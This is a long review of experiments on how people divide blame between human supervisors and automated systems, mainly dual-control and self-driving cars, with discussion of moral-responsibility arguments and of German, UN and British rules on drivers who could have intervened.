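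### Five studies of dual-control cars

Awad and colleagues ran five studies in the United States between 2016 and 2019. Study 1 had 786 participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each participant was assigned one of four dual-control cars, driven by two humans, two machines, or one of each in either order, and read about a bad intervention and a missed one. They rated each driver's blame on a 100-point scale from "not blameworthy" to "very blameworthy", and causation on another. The scores for the first three studies combine the blame and causation ratings.

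After a bad intervention, the secondary driver scored about 64 points more than the primary driver, who had held a safe course. Whether the driver was a human or a machine changed the score by only about 2 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants therefore had no general reluctance to blame machines. If a system like Toyota's Guardian wrongly took control and killed someone, participants would apparently blame it much more than the human driver. Awad and colleagues worry that drivers could learn to exploit this by not trying to correct a machine's mistaken override.

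When both drivers made a mistake, one of them by failing to intervene, humans scored about 17 points higher than machines. Most of the difference seems to come from lower scores for machines that had a human partner. A machine scored 68 when paired with another machine, but for the same behavior it scored 57.2 when a human supervised its driving and 53.4 when it supervised a human driver.

Study 2 replaced the two-human and two-machine cars with an ordinary car and a fully automated one, each with a single driver. The fully automated car scored 75.6 for failing to swerve. A machine scored 59.5 for the same failure when a human supervised it and 48.5 when it was the guardian.

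In Study 3, the driver had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five. What counts as a mistake is less obvious here, since some people think it wrong to swerve into a person who was not in danger. After a bad intervention, the driver who made the deadlier choice scored only 12 points more than the other driver. The difference between humans and machines after a missed intervention was also much smaller than before.

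Studies 4 and 5 covered only missed interventions. Their vignettes looked like newspaper articles, and participants rated blame but not causation. Study 4 used Mechanical Turk again, and the polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample for Study 5.

| Study | Participants compared | Vignette | Human's score minus machine's after a missed intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | A pedestrian dies, and swerving would have harmed nobody | 16.9 |
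| 2 | 382 | The same | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Five pedestrians die, and swerving would have killed one | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | A news article about a missed intervention | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | The same article, with a representative sample | 2.6 |

### The representative sample

The difference was in the same direction in all five studies, but it was about 17 points in the first two and only 2.6 in the sample that best represents the public. Studies 4 and 5 used the same articles and questions, so the wording can't explain why the difference shrank from 10.7 points to 2.6. Chance is also unlikely to explain it, given the sample sizes.

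Participants in Study 5 were older than those in Studies 1 and 2, and fewer had a university degree. The median age was 49 in Study 5, compared with 32 or 33 in the earlier two, and 30 percent had a degree, compared with more than half. Awad and colleagues didn't collect this data for Study 4 but expected its participants to resemble those in Studies 1 and 2. The machine's score rose from about 61 in Study 4 to 66 in Study 5, while the human's fell from about 72 to 69. The representative sample in Study 5 therefore judged the machine more harshly and the human less harshly, though the experiments don't show which characteristic of the participants caused the difference.

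The 2.6-point difference is small but fairly consistent. In Study 5, 33 of the 40 demographic subgroups that the researchers examined blamed the human more on average. But a study with 2,000 participants can detect a difference too small to matter much in practice. The 17-point difference in the first two studies is not a reliable measure of what Americans in general think.

After a missed intervention, the primary and secondary drivers' scores differed by less than 2 points in four of the five studies, and in Study 2 the secondary driver scored about 7 points lower. If participants had accepted the argument that a supervisor is especially to blame because she had the last chance to prevent the death, the secondary driver should have scored higher than the primary driver.

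### When the driver is less able to act

The drivers who failed to intervene in these studies could apparently have swerved. Beckers and colleagues wanted to know whether people blame a driver less when they think she was less able to act.

They recruited 250 people with driving licences and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. The car in their vignette drives itself successfully for a long time, reaches a situation it doesn't recognise, and asks its driver, Robyn, to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes. Each participant read one of five descriptions of what Robyn had been doing:

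- watching the car and the road attentively
- looking for a podcast on the car's entertainment system for a few seconds
- wondering for a few seconds what to have for dinner
- reading news articles for a few minutes
- daydreaming about holiday plans.

Participants first rated how aware of the situation Robyn was and how well Robyn could have taken control. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were for the accident, from 0 to 100.

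Participants understood that distraction made Robyn less aware and therefore less able to take control. Yet their ratings of Robyn's ability had no detectable effect on how responsible they held Robyn. They rated the manufacturer about 56 points less responsible than Robyn and the car about 65 points less, and they did not shift responsibility to either when they thought Robyn was less able to act.

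Participants held a distracted Robyn more responsible than an attentive one by an estimated 10 points, though the margin of error runs from almost zero to more than 20. Neither the length of the distraction nor whether Robyn had chosen it made a significant difference.

In written explanations of their ratings, many participants said that Robyn should have been supervising the car, or had voluntarily taken on that job by buying or driving it. Some cited the instructions in the car's manual. The few who mentioned that people are easily distracted or slow to react assigned Robyn less responsibility. The vignettes did not mention the research on how hard supervision is, and most participants had little experience of it. Of the 250 recruits, 137 never drove a partially automated car and 64 rarely did. Beckers and colleagues leave open whether people would judge Robyn differently if they knew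 more.

In the experiment, distraction might reduce blame by making Robyn less able to prevent the crash, but people can also blame Robyn for being distracted, as in the earlier-fault argument. These effects could cancel out, so the result doesn't prove that participants ignored ability altogether.

The case with an attentive Robyn avoids this problem because there was no distraction to criticise. Participants still held Robyn more responsible than the car or the manufacturer. But the vignette called for an immediate takeover without saying how many seconds were available, and some participants may have assumed that an attentive driver would have had enough time.

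### The effect of a manual mode

In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) varied whether the machine had a manual mode instead of how the driver behaved. They report that people blame a human more when the mode exists, even if the human lacks the time or ability to use it.

In the first experiment that Dinerstein describes in *The Illusion of Control* (2024), 97 Americans chose between two self-driving cars that were identical except that one had a manual mode and cost 10 percent more. Most wanted the manual mode, even though they had read that the automated system drove better than humans, arrived sooner and caused less wear.

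Another experiment gave 136 Norwegians a vignette set in 2035. A person has bought a fully autonomous car that is safer than a human driver. It accidentally swerves into traffic and hits another car, severely injuring both drivers. Half the participants read that the car could only drive itself. The other half read that it also had a manual mode, but the owner had chosen the autonomous one. Participants used 7-point scales to rate the owner's moral responsibility, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, and how angry they felt. They also rated how liable the owner and the manufacturer were for the victims' losses.

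Participants condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They considered the manufacturer more liable than the owner in both versions, but less so with a manual mode. People who owned cars with some automated driving gave similar answers.

The effect also appeared outside driving. In other vignettes, a robot surgeon mistook a healthy artery for a tumour and killed the patient, an AI radiologist missed an early cancer, and a stock-picking program put all of a widow's money into a company that went bankrupt hours later. In each case, when the machine had a manual mode, people put more blame on the human who had relied on the machine and held the manufacturer or hospital less liable.

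In the two versions of the Norwegian vignette, as Dinerstein describes them, the owner whose car has a manual mode has also decided not to use it, whereas the other owner made no such choice after buying the car. Participants may therefore have blamed the first owner for leaving the machine in charge, rather than for failing to grab the wheel when the car swerved. An experiment could separate these possibilities by adding an owner who had to use the autonomous mode that day, perhaps because of an injury, but could still have grabbed the wheel.

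Arnestad and colleagues examined two ways a manual mode might increase blame. People might believe that the human helped cause the accident (perceived causation), or imagine that the human might have prevented it by acting differently (counterfactual thinking). In the experiment, 454 Americans read about an autonomous car that injured a child. The researchers varied whether the car had a manual mode and whether its AI was as likely to err as a human or less likely.

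A manual mode increased both perceived causation and counterfactual thinking, and people who scored higher on either tended to blame the human more. The effect remained even when the AI was safer than a human driver. The researchers think participants accepted that the AI was safer in general but believed the human could have done better at that moment. They compare this to the legal principle of *actio libera in causa*, which holds people accountable for what they do after putting themselves in a bad position, as drunk drivers do. This principle closely resembles the earlier-fault argument.

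This fits other research that Beckers and colleagues review. When the occupant of a fully autonomous car has no pedals, steering wheel or switch to override it with, people tend to blame the vehicle or its maker. One of these studies found that when the driver can override the automation, people hold the driver about as responsible as someone driving manually.

### AI assistants and AI colleagues

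A human driver can also share the task with an AI system that only gives information and never controls the vehicle. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) tested whether people hold such a system responsible. Their experiment had 746 participants and was preregistered, meaning they recorded their plans in advance.

The vignette in *Intelligence brings responsibility* describes a driver at a junction in bad visibility as a car with priority approaches from the right. The driver's AI assistant is either inactive or active, and an active one communicates by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. The driver avoids a crash in some versions but not in others. Participants rated the responsibility of the driver and the assistant on a 200-point scale.

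When there was a crash, participants gave the driver 28 points less blame if the assistant was active, even though the driver was better informed, and gave the assistant 47 points more. The driver still received 68 points more blame than the active assistant. When there was no crash, participants gave the active assistant about as much credit as the driver. The active assistant scored 86 points more for helping to avoid a crash than for being involved in one. Whether the assistant spoke or vibrated made no difference.

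Participants divided responsibility between the driver and the assistant in this way even though they described the assistant as a tool. To test whether any tool would have the same effect, Longin and colleagues gave 194 other people the crash vignette with a warning system that did not use AI. These people rated an active warning system no more responsible than an inactive one. The driver's rating was 17 points lower when the system was active, but this difference was not significant in the main analysis. A sample of 194 can easily miss a modest effect, so the result for the driver is less clear than the result for the tool.

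Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, seem to have found that working with AI instead *increases* the responsibility people assign to the human. They ran four experiments with 1,801 participants in total. In each, two teammates at a bank processed loan applications, and an investigation found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against some applicants. One teammate was always human, and the other was either a human or an AI system. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a slider from 0 to 100, and nothing in the story suggested that one was more at fault.

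The human received 7 to 14 points more with an AI teammate than with a human one. This was true whether participants imagined themselves in the team or judged somebody else, and whether the harm was serious or minor. For instance, when the team had only put the wrong file numbers on applications, an employee paired with a human received 54 points and one paired with an AI system received 65.

Participants held themselves less responsible than their teammates. In the first experiment, they took more responsibility when working with an AI (48 points) than with a human (41 points), but on average they still assigned slightly more than half to the AI.

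The driving and banking results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Longin and colleagues compared a driver who had an active AI assistant with one whose assistant was switched off. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an employee who had an AI colleague with one who had a human colleague. Having a partner may well reduce the blame a person receives, with a machine partner reducing it less than a human one.

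### Results that point the other way

People don't seem to have a general preference for blaming humans, because machines driving alone often receive more blame than humans driving alone. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Franklin, Awad and Lagnado gave 198 people stories about a driver whose mistake caused a crash. Participants blamed machines more than humans for the same mistakes, in both simple and complex driving situations. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* also compared crashes involving automated and human-driven vehicles, and found more blame for the automated ones in five of six scenarios. These results don't contradict the five studies of dual-control cars, because the machines had no human partner to share the blame, but they suggest that the presence of a partner matters a great deal.

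*Who's to Blame* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies with 628 participants, in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously in settings that included driving, medicine and war. Participants blamed whichever one had violated a norm, and blamed humans and machines equally for doing so. In the third study, when participants blamed one more, they blamed the other less, regardless of which was the machine.

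The human in these vignettes was not supervising the machine and so did not have a supervisor's duty to correct it, which may explain the equal treatment. However, Awad and colleagues also found lower blame for machines that were supervising a human, so a duty to supervise can't be the whole explanation.

Studies of cars that a human supervises also conflict. The Society for Risk Analysis's *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver* reports research led by Peng Liu on semi-autonomous cars, in which a human must be ready to take control. People were more likely to blame the automated system and its manufacturer than the driver. But in *Plenty of blame to go around*, Copp, Cabell and Kemmelmeier (2021) gave 310 and then 260 people a vignette based on a real fatal crash. Participants held the human driver most responsible however the vignette described the driver's oversight,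 though they did not absolve the companies involved.

Comparing who receives the most blame across experiments is therefore risky. Robyn received far more blame than the manufacturer, while the owner in the Norwegian vignette received less. That may be because Robyn had to watch the road, while the car in the Norwegian vignette needed no supervision. But this can't explain Liu's result, since drivers of the semi-autonomous cars were also supposed to be ready.

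People may receive some blame even when they had no driving to do. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, found that participants blamed users of autonomous vehicles less than drivers of ordinary ones, and shifted blame to others as the user became less involved in the harm or knew less about the programming that led to it. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) reviews research in which people held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because the humans seemed to have less control, but still held them somewhat responsible at high levels of automation. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable*, warn that users of fully driverless cars, including passengers in driverless taxis, may face social pressure after a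 crash.

### How the questions affect the answers

Some of the disagreement between experiments may come from how they measure blame. Awad and colleagues let participants score each driver separately, so both could receive 100 points, or neither. Nyilasy and colleagues used a slider on which every point taken from the machine went to the human, so participants who thought it meaningless to blame a machine had to blame the human.

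In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo studied how people assign blame for real moral transgressions that involved AI. Participants who saw the AI as having a more human-like mind blamed it more. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, they also tended to blame the company less when they had to divide a fixed amount of blame, but not when they rated each party independently.

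In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined what people do when they can no longer blame the machine. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault for harms involving generative AI. The four scenarios were a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of data. Each participant judged two and could assign fault to the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, or the AI itself.

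Thirty-six percent of the participants assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Some of the AI's share went to the user or the victim, rather than the company, in 27 to 73 percent of the judgements that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it.

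None of these scenarios involved a car, but the supervisor of an automated car is in a position like the AI user's. So if people couldn't blame the machine, they might not give its manufacturer the same moderate blame score. Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the car and the company to a similar degree. But each participant saw only one of them alongside the human, so nobody had to decide who should take the car's share of the blame.

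### Competing explanations

Awad and colleagues do not settle why people blame machines less after a missed intervention. The experiments suggest several explanations, but none fits every result.

| Explanation | A result that fits | A result that is hard to explain |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer to trace a harm to a human's choice | Machines receive less blame when a human shares the car | The difference was only 2.6 points in the representative sample |
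| People imagine the human acting differently | A manual mode increases blame on the human | Robyn's perceived ability had no detectable effect |
| People think machines have little autonomy | Employees receive more responsibility with an AI teammate | People blame a lone machine more than a lone human |
| People think machines lack a human-like mind | AI that seems to have more of a mind receives more blame | Perceived mind did not predict responsibility in bank teams |
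| The human accepted a duty to watch | Robyn's critics said so | A machine with the duty to watch receives less blame than the human it is guarding |

Awad and colleagues relate their results to earlier research suggesting that people find voluntary human actions more satisfying as causes than physical events. If a house burns down after someone drops a match in a strong wind, the person seems a better explanation than the wind. People may treat a driving machine as something between the two. This would explain why they blame a machine less when a human has also made a mistake, but still blame it a lot when no human has. It doesn't explain why they would blame a lone machine *more* than a lone human. People may expect machines to drive better, so the same mistake may seem worse when a machine makes it, as the title of *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment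 of blame and trust* suggests.

Counterfactual thinking is the best explanation of the manual-mode effect, because a manual mode makes it easy to imagine the human preventing the crash. It explains the dual-control results less well, since either driver could have swerved and saved the pedestrian. The explanation would work there only if participants found it easier to imagine the human swerving than the machine doing so. Robyn's case is also hard to explain this way, because if people blamed drivers according to what they could have done, they should have blamed a less able driver less. Participants may instead have imagined Robyn acting differently earlier, by putting the news away or not relying on the automation at all.

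Nyilasy and colleagues favour perceived autonomy as the explanation. They argue that people see an AI teammate as bound by its instructions and guardrails, and so assume that the human was free to question or overrule it. In their second experiment, participants rated the human as much more autonomous than the AI. These ratings accounted for a little under half of the effect on responsibility, while perceived threats to the employee's self-worth explained none of it.

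Nyilasy and colleagues' fourth experiment measured mind perception by asking participants whether the teammate could tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember things and make plans. Participants thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this did not predict how they divided responsibility. The result seems to conflict with Joo's, although Joo examined how much people blame the AI rather than how they divide responsibility within a team. Seeming human may not matter much for drivers' assistants either, since people gave the one that spoke no more responsibility than the one that vibrated.

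The evidence for all these mediators is weakened because participants rated the human's responsibility and the supposed explanation in one questionnaire, so either judgment could have influenced the other. Someone may call a car's owner a cause of the accident because they already blame the owner. In the bank experiment, participants rated autonomy after dividing responsibility, and used the same kind of slider for both. The four bank experiments were also not preregistered.

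A better test would directly vary autonomy, the supposed explanation. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest, for example, giving the AI broad authority to decide or requiring the human to follow strict procedures. If autonomy is the explanation, either change should shift responsibility towards the AI.

A similar test could settle whether people care what a supervisor was able to do. Participants would read about an attentive supervisor who had either half a second or ten seconds to brake, in a car with or without a manual mode. The vignette would state whether anyone could have reacted in that time. If a manual mode increased blame equally at both time limits, people would be responding to the existence of the option, regardless of whether the supervisor had time to use it.

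## What these judgements can show about responsibility

Suppose people blamed a supervisor as much when she had half a second to brake as when she had ten seconds. They might be right, because she had a duty to prevent the crash and did not. They might instead be biased, because they knew she had a brake pedal and never considered whether she could have reached it in time. Or their answers might show only what the public would accept, not what she deserves.

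More than one of these readings could be correct. Someone may be right that the supervisor had a duty but wrong that she deserves blame for failing to carry it out.

### Judgements about her role

Participants had good reason to think the supervisor had a duty, because she often had one in the vignettes. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), an early account of the first three dual-control studies, describes a secondary driver whose job was to monitor the primary driver and intervene after an error. A supervisor who misses an error has not done that job, however little time she had.

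The questions also let participants answer about Robyn's role. Beckers and colleagues asked how far each party was "responsible for the accident". They deliberately kept the question broad enough to cover legal, causal, moral and role responsibility, but they interpret the answers as judgements of culpability, meaning whether someone deserves blame. A participant who gave Robyn 90 points may have meant only that taking over was her job. It was her job however distracted she was, which would explain why the ratings did not fall when her ability was lower.

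Awad and colleagues asked about blame and causation separately in their first three studies, but the answers did not differ significantly. Participants may have thought that the drivers who did most to cause the death also deserved the most blame, or they may have taken both questions to mean, roughly, "Whose fault was it?"

A supervisor's duty can't explain all the blame, however. When a fully automated car failed to swerve, the human inside, who had no part in the driving, still received a blame score of about 33 out of 100. Awad and colleagues suggest that people may see passengers as accepting some responsibility by getting into the car.

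A duty can also exist without being fair. Some participants who criticised Robyn cited the car's manual, in which the manufacturer had assigned the job of watching. If they were only repeating that assignment, their answers are not independent evidence that the manufacturer was entitled to make it.

### Responsibility and ability

The argument for bias relies on a principle from engineers who design machines that share control with people. Under this principle, nobody should have more responsibility than authority (what they are allowed to do), or more authority than ability. A supervisor would then never be responsible for more than she was able to do.

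Beckers and colleagues apply this principle by plotting participants' ratings of Robyn's responsibility against their ratings of Robyn's ability, and drawing a line where the two are equal. Participants often rated responsibility well above ability, particularly when they thought Robyn had little ability to take control. Each extra point of ability was associated with only about 0.07 extra points of responsibility, with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.23.

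The two scales probably can't be compared in this way, because 40 points of ability and 40 points of responsibility are amounts of different things. A driver who has a 40 percent chance of stopping the car and doesn't bother to try may deserve a great deal of blame. The ability condition requires that she could have prevented the crash, but it doesn't require her blame to be proportional to her chance of preventing it.

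The principle is more convincing as a rule for assigning jobs in advance. A manufacturer should not make a driver responsible for watching an uneventful road for an hour if people can't do that reliably. But if a driver who has that job reduces her own ability by reading the news, the earlier-fault argument allows her to be responsible for more than she could do at the last moment. The ratings of a distracted Robyn are therefore weak evidence of bias. The principle is a clearer objection to the manufacturer's design of the role than to blaming a driver who neglects it.

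The manual-mode experiments are better evidence, because Arnestad and colleagues report that the mode increases blame even when the human has no time to use it. People actually supervising a machine seem to judge such options differently. Faas and colleagues had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. A support system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one to choose from. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

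Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, and felt that they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. There was no significant difference between having two, four or six actions. The people with one action could still have rejected it, but this would not have saved the drone, and they seem not to have regarded rejecting it as a real choice. Faas and colleagues call an option like this a pseudo-choice. A manual mode that gives a person half a second to use it offers much the same kind of choice.

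However, people may judge themselves leniently, and this experiment did not ask observers to judge the same crash. Participants who had several actions available also felt responsible for a crash that none of those actions could have prevented. They presumably didn't know this, so their feelings reflected the choices they thought they had.

Other results count against a simple bias towards blaming humans. *In the loop, out of sync*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, reports a study in which 260 people read about a hospital's AI system that wrongly gave a patient low priority, and the patient died. In one version a nurse had to authorise each decision, in another the nurse intervened only when necessary, and in a third the nurse had effectively no control once the system was running. Participants held the nurse much less responsible in the third version.

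Participants barely distinguished between the nurse who authorised each decision and the one who intervened only when necessary. The difference ought to matter, because the first nurse is asked about every decision, while the second has to notice that something is wrong. People seem to care much more about whether a human could intervene than about how hard it would have been.

The dual-control studies suggest that any bias may favour the machine instead of counting against the human. In the first study, a human supervisor scored about 73 after failing to correct a machine and 74 after failing to correct another human. By contrast, the machine's score fell when it had a human partner. Correcting that bias would mean blaming the machine or its maker more, without necessarily blaming the supervisor less.

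### What the public will accept

When designing rules, lawmakers may want to consider people's judgements about who is to blame, even if those judgements are wrong. *In the loop, out of sync* argues that people may be less willing to comply with rules that assign responsibility in ways that seem arbitrary or unfair.

Awad and colleagues use their results to argue for protecting regulation from public opinion. They expect jurors to let manufacturers off too lightly when both the human and the machine have made a mistake, leaving companies too little reason to improve their cars. They therefore suggest that safety rules may have to come from the federal government. As a precedent, they cite the period before the 1960s, when Americans blamed crashes on driver error, and manufacturers had little liability for injuries to the people inside. Manufacturers improved their designs only after regulation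 introduced the idea that a car should protect its occupants in a crash.

Both arguments start from what the public thinks but lead to opposite recommendations. Choosing between them requires a view about who is actually responsible, which a survey can't provide.

Blame is also an imperfect guide to which rules people would accept. A second experiment in *In the loop, out of sync*, with 520 participants, varied whether the hospital's system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. When it did not, participants held the IT staff and the hospital's board more responsible, but held the nurse no less so. They might therefore have accepted a rule that made the hospital pay, even though they still blamed the nurse. Nguyen and colleagues mention research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harms caused by machines, but expected the developers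 to pay more.

### Turning opinions into rules for machines

Some researchers have gone further and proposed that machines should follow the public's moral judgements. The best-known data come from the Moral Machine experiment, an online game in which people choose whom an automated car should kill when it can't save everyone. It collected nearly 40 million responses. Some of its creators later proposed a system that would make such decisions by aggregating people's votes.

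LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that moral dilemmas can't serve as benchmarks for machines. In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset and a measure of how well a program performs on it. A program that labels photographs can be right or wrong about what they show. But if the data are people's answers to dilemmas, the score measures only how closely the program agrees with average opinion. Researchers who call a high-scoring program ethical substitute opinion for moral facts.

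LaCroix thinks this also mistakes what dilemmas are for. Philosophers design them to have no clear answer, and change the details until people's intuitions change. They can then look for a principle that explains the difference. If you have these intuitions, the principle explains why, but it doesn't follow that the intuitions are correct.

Someone who believes there are no moral facts could reply that agreement with human opinion is the best available measure. LaCroix accepts this, but objects that researchers often present measures of opinion as measures of ethics. A company could then call its car ethical because it scored well.

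LaCroix also cites Hubert Etienne, who criticises this approach for relying on what is socially acceptable instead of what is fair or right. Opinions about dilemmas may also be unstable and can depend heavily on the options available. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, discusses a study by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray that tested this. The study found that 79.7 percent of participants preferred to save people of higher social status when they had to choose, but only 12.7 percent did so when they could also choose to treat everyone equally.

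*Enter Technico* reviews a book by Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, who want public opinion to inform regulation but not settle it. The better a policy fits both public preferences and established moral theories, the more they would support it, and they would use human rights to break ties. Hölzer replies that they don't explain how to balance the preferences against the theories. A supervisor with half a second to brake would be a hard case for this method, since the public may blame her even though she is excused under most moral theories.

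### Which objections apply to overrides

LaCroix's point that dilemmas have no right answer applies to the tunnel problem and to the dual-control study in which the driver had to kill either one pedestrian or five, but not to an ordinary missed intervention, in which swerving into a free lane would harm nobody. In that case the driver ought to swerve if she can, and people disagree only about who is to blame when she doesn't. Awad and colleagues warn that findings about clear mistakes may not apply to dilemmas.

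The objection to treating opinions as moral facts applies to judgements of blame as well as to the Moral Machine responses. Even if most people blame Robyn, it does not follow that Robyn is blameworthy, just as the Moral Machine responses do not show that a car should spare people of high status.

Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, also objects that dilemmas are technically unrealistic. Current cars can't reliably detect a person's age or social status, or always count the people in front of them. They would also have to estimate the risks of swerving, whereas in the dilemmas the outcomes are known. Hölzer concludes that cars should brake by default.

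Override cases don't depend on anyone's age or status, but they stipulate what would have happened. Readers of a vignette know that the next lane was free, while a real supervisor has to check. In the experiment by Gold and colleagues, most drivers who changed lanes did not look over their shoulder first. Readers may therefore blame the supervisor for not doing something that only the readers knew was safe.

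Paulo and Kirchmair defend simplified cases as a "laboratory of the mind", a phrase they take from the philosopher James Robert Brown. They argue that realistic details would make the moral issue harder to identify. This is a good defence of comparisons between cases. The machines in the first dual-control study behaved identically whether their partner was a human or another machine, so the difference in their scores must have come from the partner, even if nobody knows exactly what a given score means.

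Such a comparison shows what influences blame but not what should influence it. Fischer faces the same limit when he compares working and broken steering, so he has to argue for his explanation as well as present the cases. The defence is also weaker for policy, because a regulator who must decide how much warning a car should give can't leave out the number of seconds.

### What a better study would separate

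A better study would ask separately whether the supervisor had a duty to intervene, whether her failure to do so caused the death, whether she deserves blame and whether she should pay. Nguyen and colleagues have shown that researchers can make such questions fairly precise. Before dividing the fault, their mock jurors learned three tests for it: whether someone took too little care, whether the harm would have happened anyway, and whether it was foreseeable. The jurors also answered yes-or-no questions based on a theory of blame by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues. The theory distinguishes an obligation to prevent harm from the capacity to prevent it, so it can describe a supervisor who was obliged to intervene but could not do so in the half a second she had.

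Adding the word "moral" to a question about responsibility is not enough to ensure that participants answer about blame. Bauer (2025), in *Teaching Experimental Philosophy to Beginners (Part 2)*, presents a study by two students, Frederike Lüttich and Jule Rüterbories, who gave 420 people in Germany a vignette about a car and a pedestrian. They asked whether the self-driving car, or in other versions the person driving, was "morally responsible". Fifty-eight percent said yes about the person, and 44 percent said yes about the car. Few philosophers think a car can deserve blame, so many of the participants who said yes about the car probably meant something else. A follow-up question about whether the car deserved punishment might have clarified what they meant.

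The study should also vary what participants know about taking over, which Beckers and colleagues did not do. Researchers could tell half the participants about the drivers on the Swedish test track who hit an obstacle despite looking at the road. If those participants blamed the supervisor less than the others did, some of the original blame probably came from ignorance. If they blamed her just as much, they might be judging her role or her decision to rely on the car.

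Finally, people may judge real crashes differently from invented ones. Awad and colleagues argue that their results apply to real crashes because the press reacted to the fatal Tesla crash of 2016 similarly to the study's participants. Coverage focused on the driver and spread a rumour, for which investigators found no evidence, that he had been watching a Harry Potter film. But this is only one crash, and the rumour was about an earlier fault, which was not part of the dual-control vignettes. Researchers could instead give participants the facts of several real crashes, including how long each driver had to react, and compare their answers with those of people who are told the same facts are fiction.

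## How laws and courts treat the person who could have intervened

A driver who supervises a machine needs to know before she sets off when she will be legally responsible for its mistakes, which depends on the country and the kind of system. Some laws require her to watch the road the whole time, while others require her to act mainly when the car prompts her. A British Act of 2024 would excuse her from driving offences even if she saw a crash coming and did nothing.

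### The supervising driver

A driver using a Level 2 system such as Tesla's keeps all the legal duties she would have without it. In a case against Tesla, the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) lists as undisputed that the operator of such a car is in control of it, is responsible for what happens and must obey all traffic laws.

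Prosecutors have enforced these duties. In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes this as probably the first felony case against someone using a partially automated system.

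This is close to the rule that whoever can override the machine is responsible for what it does. But offences such as careless driving usually require driving that falls below the standard of a competent driver, so a supervisor who had only half a second to brake should have a defence.

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, sets technical standards for supervised driving systems in the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States. The driver remains responsible, and the car must check that she is paying attention and warn her if she isn't. The drivers on the Swedish test track who watched an obstacle and still hit it would probably have passed this check.

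### Germany and the ten-second rule

Since 2017 the German Road Traffic Act has let drivers turn their attention away from the road while an advanced automated system drives. The person who switched the system on is still legally the driver. She must stay alert enough to take back control without delay when the system prompts her to, or when she realises, or should realise from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

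The second duty can require the driver to act without any request. A driver reading her email would presumably have to notice a burst tyre, but not a pedestrian whom the car had failed to detect. Under German law, she therefore keeps a small part of the supervisor's job but does not have to watch for hazards the car misses, which is the part people do worst.

UN Regulation 157 regulates cars with systems that keep them in their lane on motorways and similar roads, at first up to 60 km/h and since January 2023 up to 130 km/h. When such a system reaches its limits, it must issue a "transition demand", the regulation's name for a takeover request, and keep driving. If the driver does not respond, the car must bring itself to a stop, but normally no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. Nearly every driver who responds at all begins acting within that time.

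The ten seconds are not guaranteed, because the car may begin to stop at once after a severe failure. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself. The regulation thus has the car handle emergencies and the human take over when the handover is foreseeable, much as the German ethics commission recommended.

German law also separates payment from blame. A car's keeper, usually its owner, must compensate victims whether or not anybody was at fault, and compulsory insurance covers the cost. In Britain, under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. Both arrangements resemble the shared insurance that Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin proposed.

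### Britain's user-in-charge

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a legal role, the "user-in-charge". This is a person who sits in an authorised car, in a position to control it, while its automated system drives. The user-in-charge does not commit any offence that arises from the way the car is driven.

The immunity can continue after she takes the wheel. Suppose the car heads for a pedestrian and she grabs the wheel half a second before impact. She is still immune for what the car did, unless the offence also results from her own driving falling below the standard expected of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". Those circumstances include having only half a second to respond, so the Act builds something like the ability condition into the offence.

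Her immunity ends in several situations:

- The car has issued a transition demand and the period for responding has run out. She may keep the immunity even then if the car breaches certain requirements of its authorisation.
- She has deliberately tampered with the car so that the system works where it should not, or knows that someone else has.
- She leaves the car parked or stopped illegally.
- The car uses a road without paying the toll.

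She also remains the driver for other legal purposes. The immunity does not cover her own condition or qualifications, so it does not protect her if she is drunk or has no licence.

A user-in-charge who relies on the immunity in court must prove that the system was driving and that the time for responding had not run out. She will presumably need the car's data to prove this, and the company whose system failed may hold that data.

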